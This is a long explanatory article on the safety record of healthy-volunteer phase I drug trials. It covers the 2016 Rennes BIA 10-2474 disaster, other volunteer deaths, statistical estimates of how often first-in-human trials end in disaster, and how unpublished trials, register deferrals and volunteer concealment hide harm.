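The drug in the Rennes trial, BIA 10-2474 from the Portuguese company Bial, had looked safe for months. It blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Researchers hoped FAAH inhibitors would relieve conditions such as pain and anxiety without the mental side effects of cannabis. Other companies had already tested FAAH inhibitors in people, who tolerated them well.

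Biotrial, a French contract research company, ran the trial at its unit in Rennes. The protocol covered single rising doses, interaction with food, repeated rising doses and the drug's effects in the body. Karakunnel and colleagues report that single doses of up to 100 mg raised no safety concerns. In the repeated-dose part, four cohorts took the drug daily at 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg. The fifth cohort started in early January 2016, with six men taking 50 mg daily and two taking placebo.

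A man who took 50 mg a day for five days swallowed 250 mg in total, although the daily dose looked safe because it was only half of the largest single dose. France's social affairs inspectorate found in its official inquiry, *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), that Bial and Biotrial had chosen 50 mg before blood-level data from the 20 mg cohort were available. Nor did anyone know for certain that blood levels of the drug rose in proportion to the dose. The inspectors held Bial responsible for a choice that was not cautious enough.

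The protocol had a stopping rule, but it covered the wrong events. It suspended dose escalation if at least half of a cohort had *severe* adverse events, meaning events that kept them from their daily activities. It set no threshold for *serious* events, such as a hospital admission. The rule also applied only to the move to the next dose. The protocol did not specify when to stop dosing within a cohort, so it allowed staff to keep giving the drug to the other volunteers even if one was in hospital in grave danger.

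### The sixth dose

On Sunday 10 January, the day of the fifth dose, a volunteer named Guillaume Molinet fell ill. A doctor saw him four times that day before Biotrial's team sent him to Rennes university hospital, acknowledging that the drug might be the cause. The inspectors had no major criticism of his care up to that point.

His condition worsened in the early hours of Monday. That morning, more than ten hours after his admission, Biotrial gave the other men in the cohort their sixth dose at the usual time, without first asking the hospital how he was. D'Autume and Duhamel counted this as the first of three major failings, and rejected any suggestion that the hospital should have volunteered the news.

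The second failing was that Biotrial told the other men nothing about Molinet's condition before they took the drug. The consent form had promised them any significant new information that might affect their willingness to continue, and French law required the company to ask for their consent again. The third was that Bial and Biotrial did not tell the medicines agency until Thursday 14 January, although they had already suspended dosing. The inspectors were more lenient about this failing because the rules on urgent reporting were vague.

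Molinet died about a week after his admission. The other five men who had taken the drug also went into hospital, and four of them had neurological problems. Molinet never took the sixth dose, so it cannot have contributed to his death. It is harder to say whether it injured the others, who might have fallen ill after five doses anyway. Still, delaying that dose for a phone call would barely have disrupted the trial.

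The inspectors found little that broke the rules apart from the handling of the emergency. They considered the animal data sufficient and the protocol consistent with regulations and normal practice, but they thought the protocol protected volunteers poorly. Bial had not considered the drug high-risk, so it planned no special precautions to limit how many people were exposed at once. It also planned only standard checks for effects on targets other than FAAH, and almost no formal testing of the volunteers' mental and neurological state.

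The repeated-dose cohort had no sentinels, but a sentinel who started one day before the others, as is usual, would not have helped much. He would have felt well when they took their first dose, and probably their second and third. He would have needed to start nearly a week before them to protect them.

### What damaged the men's brains?

The French medicines agency's expert committee concluded that the Rennes accident was "clearly linked to the molecule tested". According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique de Rennes le rapport final désigne la toxicité*, the committee thought the most likely cause was the toxicity of the molecule itself, rather than, for example, a manufacturing fault. The committee's chairman, Bernard Bégaud, said that the companies seemed to have followed the rules overall but had several times forgotten rules of common sense.

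Blocking FAAH alone probably did not cause the injuries, because people had tolerated other drugs that block it. A much lower dose of BIA 10-2474 would also have blocked nearly all of the enzyme, so the higher doses could add little except effects on other targets. Karakunnel and colleagues report that, based on later laboratory work, the drug probably acted on several lipases, enzymes that process fats in the brain, and so may have disturbed how nerve cells handle fats. They add that nobody has established a definitive cause.

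The lipase explanation fits the pattern of harm fairly well. An effect on secondary targets might appear only once enough of the drug had built up, which would explain why single doses were uneventful and why the illness came on suddenly on the fifth day. Messmer notes that the effect might be specific to certain species, and that more testing on human cells and tissue might have revealed it. She also writes that, after the accident, investigators found more extensive brain damage in the test animals than first thought. If so, people may have missed a warning sign in the Rennes animals, though there was none in the London monkeys.

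The Paris prosecutor offered another possible explanation for Molinet's death. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais cliniques de Rennes le patient décédé avait une pathologie endocrânienne occulte* reported him as saying that Molinet had an undetected disease of the blood vessels inside his skull. This could explain why he fared worse than the rest of the cohort, but not why four other men became ill within days of him.

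The trouble may have begun earlier, with a former gendarme who took 10 mg doses in November 2015. Biotrial offered him a brain scan after Molinet's death. The scan showed signs of a stroke that was "not recent", according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Essai de Rennes nouvelle enquête judiciaire après un AVC*. If the stroke came after he took the drug, the trial missed a warning at a fifth of the dose that killed Molinet; otherwise, screening had admitted a man with an existing brain injury. The timing is disputed, so the case is weak evidence for either explanation.

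### The French criminal investigation

In June 2016 the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into involuntary manslaughter and involuntary injury, without naming a suspect. The investigating judges had to decide whether criminal fault had contributed to the harm or it was a scientific accident. A separate inquiry covered the former gendarme's stroke.

About a year after Molinet's death, the judges appointed a panel of experts. His family's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin (*Essai clinique de Rennes, désignation d'un comité d'experts*) that the panel would review all the work of the inspectorate and the medicines agency, because parts of the story remained unclear. The official inquiry had found major failings, but it was not a court, and the question of criminal responsibility remained open.

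The lawyer also claimed that about a hundred volunteers had experienced side effects. That is hard to reconcile with a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, which gave the number enrolled as 90. A count of side effects would show little anyway, since most volunteers in an ordinary trial report some adverse event.

### Other deaths

Several other healthy volunteers have died in research, some in studies that were not testing a new medicine. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old technician at a Johns Hopkins asthma centre in Baltimore, joined an academic study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. The researchers asked volunteers to inhale hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug, to block certain nerves. Roche developed a cough, her lungs failed, and she died about a month after inhaling the drug.

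The volunteers in this study inhaled the drug one at a time, which was a version of sentinel dosing. The first developed a cough and breathlessness. The investigator did not promptly report this to the ethics board, and he dosed two more people, the second of whom was Roche. He had also missed reports from the 1950s that linked hexamethonium to lung damage, and had not sought permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use the drug in this way. As in Rennes, the staff kept dosing volunteers after one fell ill, without finding out what the illness meant.

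Hoi Yan Wan, a 19-year-old student, died in 1996 after a bronchoscopy at the University of Rochester in New York State. Researchers had passed a tube into her lungs to collect cells, and she received too much lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The protocol set no upper limit on the dose.

In Dublin in 1984, Niall Rush died after receiving eproxindine, an experimental drug for abnormal heart rhythms. He had not told the researchers that he had received a long-acting antipsychotic injection the day before. His death shows a limit of medical screening, which relies partly on what volunteers choose to disclose.

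Jesse Gelsinger's well-known death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 does not belong on the list because he was not a healthy volunteer. He had a mild form of the disease under study.

Suicides are the hardest deaths to attribute to a drug. Traci Johnson, aged 19, killed herself in February 2004 while living in Eli Lilly's research unit in Indianapolis. She had taken high doses of duloxetine, which Lilly was preparing to sell as an antidepressant, and had switched to placebo a few days earlier. Her death could have been caused by the drug, by stopping it, or by neither.

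In 2019 a man in Japan killed himself soon after a trial in which he had taken repeated doses of E2082, an experimental epilepsy drug from Eisai. He had reportedly told staff about hallucinations at a follow-up visit the day before his death. Japan's health ministry concluded that it could not rule out the drug as the cause. The case against E2082 is stronger than the case against duloxetine because the hallucinations were a new psychiatric symptom shortly after he had taken a drug that acts on the brain.

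Some suicides would occur in trials even if no drug ever caused one. If 100,000 healthy people a year each spend about 25 days under observation, they are observed for a total of roughly 6,800 person-years. At a rate of 10 to 15 suicides per 100,000 people per year, which is typical of young adults in many countries, we would expect 0.7 to 1 suicide a year during observation. Screening for psychiatric illness should lower the true number. A single suicide is therefore weak evidence against a drug unless something else, such as a new symptom, also implicates the drug.

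### The cases side by side

| Trial | Harm | When the harm came | Safeguard that was absent | Safeguard that was present and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eproxindine, Dublin, 1984 | One death | Soon after a dose | A check for undisclosed medicines | Medical screening |
| Bronchoscopy study, Rochester, 1996 | One death | After a single procedure | An upper limit on the anaesthetic | Ethics review of the protocol |
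| Hexamethonium, Baltimore, 2001 | One death | First dose | FDA review | Dosing one person at a time; the literature search |
| Duloxetine, Indianapolis, 2004 | One suicide, cause uncertain | After repeated doses and a switch to placebo | Unclear | Screening and residence in the unit |
| TGN1412, London, 2006 | Six men critically ill | First dose | Sentinel dosing | A starting dose based on animal data |
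| BIA 10-2474, Rennes, 2016 | One death, four men with neurological injuries | After five or six daily doses | A rule for stopping within a cohort | Dose escalation |
| E2082, Japan, 2019 | One suicide, drug not ruled out | After repeated doses had ended | Close observation once he reported hallucinations | The follow-up visit |

The table lists cases that became widely known, usually because someone died or several people fell ill at once. It is likely to be most complete for deaths in rich countries with an active press, and least complete for people who nearly died and recovered. Karakunnel and colleagues report that 0.04% of the more than 8,000 volunteers in the British survey of 1986–87 had potentially life-threatening adverse events. That is about three people in one country in one year, and none of them appears in the table.

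The most recent known case dates from 2019. Later deaths of healthy volunteers could be missing from the public record if the company, the regulator and the family did not publicise them.

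## How common could disasters be without showing up in these studies?

If about a tenth of Pfizer's trials were first-in-human, as many as 7% of first-in-human trials could end in disaster and Pfizer's clean record still wouldn't be very surprising. The real rate is probably much lower. The disasters that became public suggest a rate closer to one in 1,000 first-in-human trials in healthy volunteers, though that estimate rests mainly on two cases. Pfizer's several hundred trials are too few to tell these rates apart.

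### What zero deaths can prove

A research unit with no deaths may be safe or it may have been lucky. The usual approach is to ask how high the risk could be before a clean record would take an implausible amount of luck. Suppose that an event has the same probability, p, on each of n independent occasions. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians draw the line at a 5% chance, so the highest plausible p is the one that solves

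(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large, the equation has a simple approximate solution. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If nothing went wrong on n independent occasions, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for any confidence level. The 99% limit, for example, is about 4.6/n.

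The limit is not an estimate of the risk, which may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends using the rule to assign a frequency to side effects first reported after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is.

Nobody died in the 11,028 participations that Emanuel's team counted, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of death is about 3/11,028, or 1 in 3,700. A risk that high would mean about 27 deaths a year among the 100,000 people who volunteer worldwide, according to Penn Today's figure.

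When a study reports no cases of harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many people they followed, and for how long. Pfizer's staff would almost certainly have noticed a death during a trial, but they could easily have missed a harm that took a year to appear.

### Volunteers in a trial are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each occasion is independent, but volunteers in a trial take the same drug, often at the same dose. TGN1412 left all six men who took it critically ill, and BIA 10-2474 killed or injured five of the six men in the last cohort. A year later, the four injured survivors still had serious neurological complications (Kimmelman and Federico, 2017, *Consider drug efficacy before first-in-human trials*). If a dose seriously injures one member of a cohort, it is likely to injure others.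 Six unharmed volunteers in one cohort are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about the drug than to six.

It makes more sense to treat each trial as one chance for a disaster. Pfizer ran 394 trials without one, so the upper limit is 3/394, or about 0.8% of trials. The London and Rennes trials gravely injured 11 people, an average of 5.5 per trial. If every disaster injured that many, a volunteer's risk of grave injury could be as high as 5.5 times the limit from the simple calculation, or about 1 in 670.

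Even 394 is too high, because many of those trials probably tested drugs that people had already taken, and so were very unlikely to end in disaster. Several trials may also have tested the same compound, and a company has little reason to keep testing a drug that gravely injured someone in its first trial.

The upper limit on the disaster rate depends most on how many of the 394 trials were first-in-human. Fukase and colleagues cite an estimate that about a tenth of healthy-volunteer trials are. If that holds for Pfizer's trials, about 39 were first-in-human, and the upper limit is about 7% per first-in-human trial. If the share was a quarter, as in the Italian trials, there were about 98 and the limit is 3%.

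Counting trials instead of men can greatly raise the upper limit. None of the known disasters was among the 12 repeated-dose Bayer trials that Jung and colleagues pooled. Treating the 370 men who took a drug as independent gives an upper limit of 0.8%. If each trial tested a different compound, there were only 12 independent occasions, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), gives 22%. (The shortcut gives 25%, but it is inaccurate for a number as small as 12.) Companies usually test single doses first, so a compound that caused a disaster at its first dose, as TGN1412 did, would probably never have reached repeated-dose trials like these.

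| What counts as one occasion | Occasions without a disaster | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A participation (Pfizer) | 11,028 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,700 |
| A trial (Pfizer) | 394 | 0.8% |
| A first-in-human trial, if a quarter of Pfizer's were | 98 | 3% |
| A first-in-human trial, if a tenth of Pfizer's were | 39 | 7% |
| A compound (Bayer) | 12 | 22% |

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), written after the London disaster, also argued for counting trials. It examined figures from a voluntary body that the industry's trial units had formed after healthy volunteers died in Dublin and Cardiff. The body had recorded 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 healthy volunteers from 1992 to 2000, or 2.1 per 1,000. That rate is a little below Pfizer's, but the body did not report how many trials the events came from.

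The statisticians assumed 10 to 40 volunteers per trial, which implies between about 2,000 and 8,000 trials. If 150 of those had at least one serious adverse event, the rate was between 2% and 7.5%. Most of those events were presumably hospital stays rather than disasters.

### Estimating the rate from known disasters

Another way to estimate the rate is to divide the known disasters by the number of first-in-human trials. The public disasters are easy to list, but the number of trials is harder to find because regulators did not always keep track of which trials were first-in-human.

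In August 2006, the Royal Statistical Society asked the UK regulator for the designs and serious adverse events of recent phase I trials. The regulator first refused because of the cost. Its databases of trials and safety reports had no common identifiers, and it had not flagged first-in-human trials until June 2006. After an appeal, an official extracted the information for a sample of the trials.

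In the 30 months from May 2004 to October 2006, the regulator approved 17 first-in-human trials of biological drugs in healthy volunteers. One was the TGN1412 trial, which makes the rate 1 in 17, or 6%. For chemical drugs, the official looked only at the first three months of 2005 and found 32 such trials. None had a report of a suspected serious and unexpected reaction to the drug. If approvals ran at that pace throughout the 30 months, there were about 320 chemical trials, and the combined rate for both kinds of drug was about 1 in 340.

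Both rates are probably too high, because the statisticians chose that period in response to the disaster, and a short period chosen to include a rare event makes the event look more common than it is. The 1 in 17 is also very imprecise, since one disaster in 17 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.15% to 29%.

The European Medicines Agency's *Improving safety of first-in-human clinical trials* (2016) covers many more trials. The agency counted about 14,700 phase I trials in the European Union from 2005 to May 2016, with 305,000 participants. About 3,100 were first-in-human. Apart from the Rennes trial, the agency knew of only one severe incident in that time. Two disasters in about 3,100 first-in-human trials is a rate of about 1 in 1,550.

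That total appears to include trials in patients, which should be excluded because both disasters involved healthy volunteers. In the UK sample, 32 of the 55 chemical trials and 17 of the 32 biological ones used healthy volunteers. Allowing for the much larger number of chemical trials, the share is about 58%. If the rest of the EU was similar, there were roughly 1,800 first-in-human trials in healthy volunteers, and about 1 in 900 ended in disaster.

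| Basis | Disasters | First-in-human trials | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, biological drugs, healthy volunteers, 2004–2006 | 1 | 17 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 670 to 1 in 3.5 |
| UK, all drugs, healthy volunteers, 2004–2006 | 1 | about 340 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 60 |
| EU, healthy volunteers only, 2005–2016 | 2 | about 1,800 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 250 |
| EU, including patients, 2005–2016 | 2 | 3,100 | 1 in 1,550 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 430 |

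The estimate of 1 in 900 is the most useful, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two even before allowing for chance. If only a third of the EU's first-in-human trials used healthy volunteers, the rate would be about 1 in 500. The estimate could also be too high, because the agency published its count in response to the Rennes trial, so the period it covers ends just after a disaster. No later disaster among healthy volunteers in the EU has become public. If first-in-human trials continued at the earlier pace of about 270 a year, extending the count to 2026 would lower the rate to about 1 in 1,700.

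Recent figures can't confirm that pace. CTIS.eu's *Clinical trials by phase*, an unofficial guide to the EU's current trial register, listed 807 first-in-human trials in July 2026, but 323 of them were still recruiting, and the list does not separate trials in patients from those in healthy volunteers.

A reasonable range for the disaster rate is therefore 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000 first-in-human trials in healthy volunteers. This assumes the public record contains every disaster. If it contains only half of them, the rates double.

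Japan's figures fit this range, although they require more guesswork. Fukase and colleagues report enrolments for 2004 to 2023 that would amount to about 8,000 trials at Pfizer's average of 28 participations per trial. If 10% to 21% of those trials were first-in-human (21% is the share among all phase I trials in the EU), Japan had about 800 to 1,700 first-in-human trials. The only known possible disaster in that period is the suicide after the trial of E2082 in 2019. If it counts as a first-in-human disaster, the rate is between 1 in 800 and 1 in 1,700. If the drug did not cause the death, Japan had no known disasters, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of between about 1 in 270 and 1 in 570.

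The worldwide total fits less well. The EU had two disasters per 305,000 participants. Outside the EU, more than 70,000 healthy people a year probably joined phase I trials, or about 1.4 million over 20 years. At the EU's rate, there would have been about nine disasters among them, but the only well-known one since 2005 is the E2082 case. Chance could explain much of the gap, because two disasters are too few to estimate the EU's rate precisely, and at the lowest rate compatible with them, only about one would be expected outside the EU. Disasters in some countries may also never have become public.

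If disasters struck 1 in 900 first-in-human trials, Pfizer would probably have seen none. It ran between 39 and 98 such trials, which would have given it only a 4% to 10% chance of seeing even one disaster. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 2,700 trials, or around 17 years of trials across the whole EU at its pace before 2016, so no single company's records could settle how common disasters are.

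### A few trials can account for most of the harm

The median trial has no serious adverse events, but the average harm per trial can still be substantial, because one disaster can do more harm than hundreds of ordinary hospital stays.

Suppose 1,000 first-in-human trials each gave the drug to 36 people, the median for controlled trials in the UK sample. At Pfizer's average rate of 1 in 1,000, those 36,000 people would have about 36 ordinary drug-related serious adverse events, and more than 960 of the trials would have none. If a volunteer loses three days to each event, the total is about 110 days.

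We also add one disaster, at a rate of about 1 in 1,000 trials. One of the two EU disasters killed a man, so we assume that half of all disasters kill one person, who loses 40 years of life. The average loss per disaster is then 20 years, or 7,300 days, not counting injuries to survivors. The disaster accounts for about 98% of the days lost. If disasters were ten times rarer, they would still account for nearly 90%.

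The exact percentages depend on these assumptions, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of them. It supports the objection in *Time to abandon three-phase trials?* (Metcalfe, 2016), a statistician's letter to *The BMJ* about Emanuel's study. Metcalfe accepted that the risk may be small but pointed out that the consequences can be tragic.

For someone deciding whether to join, the risk of disaster is still low. If the EU's estimated 1,800 trials each gave a drug to 36 people, about 65,000 people took one. Eleven of them were gravely injured, and one of the eleven died. Taking the drug in one first-in-human trial therefore carried a risk of roughly 1 in 6,000 of grave injury and 1 in 65,000 of death. Both figures are averages over many harmless compounds and a very few harmful ones.

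An average like this is hard to estimate from a few hundred trials. Most samples of that size will contain no disaster, so the average harm in them will be below the true average. The few that contain one will make the trials look far more dangerous than they are.

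## How much harm goes uncounted?

Most phase I trials never appear in a journal, and sponsors can often keep the details off public registers for years, so the safety record may leave out much of the harm. These gaps mostly don't explain the low recorded rate of ordinary serious adverse events (SAEs). The best estimates come from research units' own files, and unpublished trials would need more than twice the SAE rate of published ones to double the overall rate. Missing reports matter more for rare disasters and for harm that appears after volunteers have gone home.

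### Most trials never reach a journal

In *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials* (2009), Decullier, Chan and Chapuis followed up drug trials that 25 French ethics committees had approved in 1994. Seven years later they asked the investigators what had become of each trial. Only 21 of the 127 completed phase I trials (17%) had led to a journal article, compared with 43% of later-phase trials. The main reason phase I investigators gave for not publishing was confidentiality. About a third of the unpublished phase I trials had produced some other document, most often an internal report.

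Van den Bogert, Souverein and colleagues (2016), in *Non-Publication Is Common among Phase 1, Single-Center, Not Prospectively Registered*, searched for publications themselves instead of relying on investigators' answers. They took every drug trial that Dutch ethics boards had reviewed in 2007 and looked for articles eight to nine years later. They found articles for 41 of the 119 phase I trials (34.5%). Cancer trials, which usually enrol patients, raised that figure, with 13 of 19 published. Of the other 100 trials, most of which would have used healthy volunteers, 28 were published, leaving 72% unpublished.

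Trials of drugs that companies abandon seem especially likely to leave no public results. In *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology*, Lucassen, Schutte and colleagues (2026) looked for full results from early trials in cancer patients. Results were missing for 7 of 64 trials (11%) of drugs that later won European approval, and for 22 of 57 trials (39%) of drugs that companies had dropped. The team found the dropped drugs' trials by searching public registers, so the true gap may be wider because the search would have missed unregistered trials.

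These studies show that many results are missing, but not that the missing trials were more harmful. None of the 12 French phase I trials with inconclusive or unfavourable results was published in a journal, while 18 of the 71 that confirmed the investigators' hypothesis were. That difference could be due to chance, and an unfavourable result need not involve harm. It might mean only that a drug left the blood faster than expected.

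Trials that stop early are a better place to look for hidden harm, because a serious injury is one reason to stop. In the Netherlands, across all phases, 33% of trials that stopped early were published in a journal, compared with 64% of those that finished. The published record therefore probably understates harm, though perhaps not by much. Trials that stopped early made up 18% of all the Dutch trials and 10% of the published ones. Even if they had ten times as many serious adverse events per participant as the rest, the published average would be about a quarter too low.

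There are also innocent reasons for not publishing. Decullier and colleagues cite research showing that companies abandon about a third of experimental drugs mainly for economic reasons. When van den Bogert and colleagues asked investigators why trials had gone unpublished, the most common answer was that they had other priorities. But only 55 of the 240 investigators replied, and one who was hiding an injury would be unlikely to say so.

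An unpublished result can endanger later volunteers even if it has little effect on the average rate of harm. Decullier and colleagues point to an earlier, unpublished trial of an antibody similar to TGN1412. They write that the injuries to the six men in London might have been avoided if its results had been known.

### What sponsors can keep off public registers

Public registers could make up for missing articles, but sponsors do not always have to list phase I trials in them. A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register trials and release the results within a year of completion, but phase I trials are exempt, according to Medical Xpress' *Extensive publication bias for Phase I drug trials* (2009). Lucassen and colleagues noted in 2026 that sponsors still do not have to enter them on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, although many do so voluntarily.

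The European Union used to leave most phase I trials in adults off its public register. Its Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022, requires sponsors to register them. ISRCTN, a registry that many British sponsors use, describes the accompanying disclosure rules in its *Guidance for applicants using the deferral process* (2022). Sponsors could publish a few details at the start and withhold the rest, including the results, until 30 months after the trial ended. The stated reasons were that phase I details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them has "negligible benefit to the public".

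Britain now allows much longer delays. Since 28 April 2026, the law has required sponsors of most drug trials to publish a summary of results within 12 months of completion. But the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics committees, automatically gives a 30-month deferral to phase I trials that involve only healthy volunteers. The sponsor can ask at the outset to extend the deferral for results to 90 months, and later to ten years. The authority says it will normally grant requests made on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

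Sponsors must still publish a minimal record. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* gives "bioequivalence in 24 healthy volunteers" as an example of how the record might describe a trial. It explains that the deferral is automatic because companies want to be sure their commercial interests will be protected if they run trials in Britain.

| Rules | Registration of a healthy-volunteer phase I trial | Latest date for public results |
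|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007 law | Not required | None |
| European Union, disclosure rules as of 2022 | Limited details at the start, the rest up to 30 months after the end | 30 months after the end |
| United Kingdom, from April 2026 | Minimal record at the start, full details up to 30 months after the end | 30 months after the end, or up to 10 years with extensions |

ISRCTN's *Phase 1 trial* (2025) is a typical deferred record, from before the British deferral became automatic. It concerns a trial that CellCentric sponsored at Fortrea's unit in Leeds, the unit whose trials Barton and colleagues pooled. The enrolment target was eight healthy men. Enrolment ran from 29 January to 4 February 2025, the trial ended on 2 March, and the record appeared on 4 August.

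The record lists the investigator and the sponsor but not the drug, the dose or what the researchers measured. Each of those fields contains the same note that full details will follow within 30 months of the trial's end. The sponsor could therefore wait until September 2027, although it gave March 2026 as its intended publication date. A reader can't tell from this record whether any of the eight men went to hospital.

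Under the British policy that ISRCTN described in 2022, a deferral ended immediately if a trial stopped early for safety reasons. That rule would have applied to a disaster like the one in London, but not to a single hospital admission in a trial that then finished as planned.

The existence of British phase I trials, at least, is well documented. The Health Research Authority's *Clinical Trial Registration Audit Report* covered 59 phase I trials approved in the first half of 2021. Of these, 57 met the registration requirement, five of them because they had a deferral. The sponsors of the other two did not reply.

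Results are much harder to find. Sponsors told the Health Research Authority that they had posted results on a public register for 32% of the British clinical trials, of all phases, that finished in 2023, and had not done so for 44%. They had not sent in a final report for the other 24%. The figure for phase I is probably lower than 32%, because under national policy sponsors were not expected to make the findings of early-phase trials public.

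### Who decides what the drug caused?

The investigators and sponsors who decide whether an SAE was drug-related may prefer to blame something else. The Pfizer figures limit how much this could matter. Assessors attributed 16 SAEs to neither the drug nor a procedure, and four of those happened to people on placebo. If the assessors were wrong about all of the other 12, there were 23 drug-related events instead of 11, or 2.1 per 1,000 participations instead of 1.0. The real error must be smaller, because the events they judged unrelated included appendicitis and dengue fever. The assessors may also have blamed the drug for some events it did not cause.

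Harm is hardest to attribute to a drug when the drug only slightly raises the rate of a common illness. Suppose one volunteer in each of six small trials of similar drugs develops an irregular heartbeat. Each investigator could reasonably attribute it to chance or an undetected heart condition. Someone who saw all six reports would be more suspicious, but if most of the trials are unpublished, perhaps only a regulator could make the connection.

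Even the total omits harm that appears after follow-up ends. Investigators typically monitor volunteers for about 25 days, so a drug that slowly damaged the liver or raised the risk of cancer could look harmless. The records clearly understate harm, but nobody knows by how much.

To double Pfizer's SAE rate, delayed harm would have to add another 34 events, three times as many as assessors attributed to the drugs during the trials. That much delayed harm seems unlikely from drugs that leave the body within days, but it is harder to rule out for drugs that stay for months or have permanent effects.

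Assessing risk one study at a time also cannot account for harm that builds up over many trials, as *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* points out. To detect such harm, researchers would need to follow individual volunteers for years after their trials. Fukase and colleagues report that Japan's volunteer register records when each person last took a study drug but deletes personal data after two years.

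### What volunteers hide

Volunteers have a financial reason to hide anything that might exclude them from a trial. In *Concealment and fabrication by experienced research subjects* (2013), Devine and colleagues surveyed 100 people who had joined at least two studies in the past year. Three-quarters said they had at some point concealed health information from researchers to avoid being excluded. About a third had hidden a health problem, and 28% had hidden a prescribed medicine. These were all frequent participants, so concealment may be less common among phase I volunteers in general.

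Concealment by volunteers can make the safety record look worse or better. A volunteer who hides an illness or medicine is more likely to be harmed, as Niall Rush was in Dublin, and that harm counts against the trial. But a volunteer who doesn't report a symptom, perhaps for fear of being sent home without full pay, makes the drug look milder. This probably affects counts of headaches and nausea much more than counts of SAEs, because volunteers living in the unit can't easily hide a hospital admission from staff, although they can more easily do so after discharge.

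Some volunteers also hide their participation in other trials. Over-volunteering means joining a trial before the required wait after the last one is over, or joining two at once. It could expose someone to two experimental drugs together, and if that person then fell ill, investigators might blame the wrong drug.

The largest set of figures on over-volunteering comes from Japan, where an association of research units has run a shared register since 1991. Fukase and colleagues report that units using it screened 866,534 volunteers from 2004 to 2023 and detected 22,385 attempts at over-volunteering, or 2.58%. The yearly rate ranged from 1.72% to 3.92%. Some attempts must have gone undetected, because the register is voluntary, some institutions don't use it because of the annual fee, and it leaves out units that only test generic drugs.

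Britain's register, the Over-Volunteering Prevention Service (TOPS), is free to use, and research ethics committees have required it for healthy-volunteer trials since 2013. The only published British figures on over-volunteering come from one research site, which screened 767 to 1,811 people a year from 1997 to 2011. After the site began using TOPS in 2002, the share of potential over-volunteers rose from about 1% to a peak of 4.6% within two years, presumably because staff could now detect them. It then fell gradually to below 1%. Fukase and colleagues suggest that volunteers at the British site had learned about the register, while Japanese volunteers are less aware of theirs.

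The figures for both countries are for attempts that staff detected, so those volunteers could be turned away. In countries without a register, similar attempts would often succeed. France, Britain and Malaysia are the only countries with compulsory registers. France also caps a volunteer's trial earnings at €6,000 a year, which reduces the incentive to cheat.

Over-volunteering probably has little effect on the overall SAE rate, even where nobody checks for it. If 2.58% of participations involved over-volunteers and each of those carried ten times the usual risk of an SAE, the overall rate would be about 23% higher than without the extra risk. If those over-volunteers instead had the usual risk but hid every SAE, the recorded rate would be only 2.58% too low.

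### Why hardy volunteers are over-represented

Volunteers who feel fine after a trial and need money have good reason to join another, while those who had a frightening reaction may never return. People who tolerate drugs well therefore fill a growing share of trial places.

Many volunteers return repeatedly. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* (Fisher, McManus and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 178 people taking part in trials at seven American clinics, who had joined 1,948 trials between them. Only 21% were in their first trial, and just over half had joined at least five. Most rated the overall risk of phase I trials as medium or higher, yet 97 of the 178 felt that they personally were safe. People who expect to be harmed are presumably less likely to sign up again.

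An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 80 of every 100 new volunteers tolerate drugs well and join ten trials each, while the other 20 are more sensitive and stop after two. The sensitive volunteers are 20% of the people but account for 40 of the 840 participations, or about 5%. Suppose also that sensitive volunteers have 10 SAEs per 1,000 participations and the others have 1. The average risk for a newcomer is then 2.8 per 1,000, but the rate across all participations is 1.4.

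Every SAE in this example is counted, and the rate of 1.4 is correct for the people who took part, but it understates the risk for someone considering their first trial. It would also mislead anyone who used it to predict how patients or the general public would react to the same drugs.

The Pfizer data again provide a rough limit. The 4,620 volunteers had 11,028 participations, of which 4,620 were a volunteer's first at a Pfizer unit. If all 34 SAEs had happened in those first participations, the rate would have been 7.4 per 1,000, about 2.4 times the overall rate. The rate for people new to any trial could be higher still, because some of the 4,620 had probably joined trials elsewhere. But it is very unlikely that every SAE happened in a first participation.

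Experienced volunteers also choose their trials carefully. In *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, Fisher, Monahan and Walker (2019) quote a man who had joined about 70 trials and refused any drug that acted on his nervous system. Another wanted to know how many times a drug had been tested on people. Volunteers sometimes disagree about what is safe. One woman preferred the first cohort because the dose would be low, while a man who had joined ten trials preferred the second or third because other people would already have taken the drug.

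These choices do not remove harm from the overall count if someone else takes the volunteer's place, and they may shift the risk to people with less experience or less choice. They also make an experienced volunteer's clean history weak evidence that a riskier trial would be safe.

### Wouldn't regulators know?

Regulators may know about injuries that were never published, because sponsors must tell them about serious, unexpected reactions whether or not the results ever reach a journal. In the United States, sponsors must also notify all the investigators in the trial, according to an FDA spokesperson quoted in BioSpace's *Navigating Deaths During Clinical Trials*.

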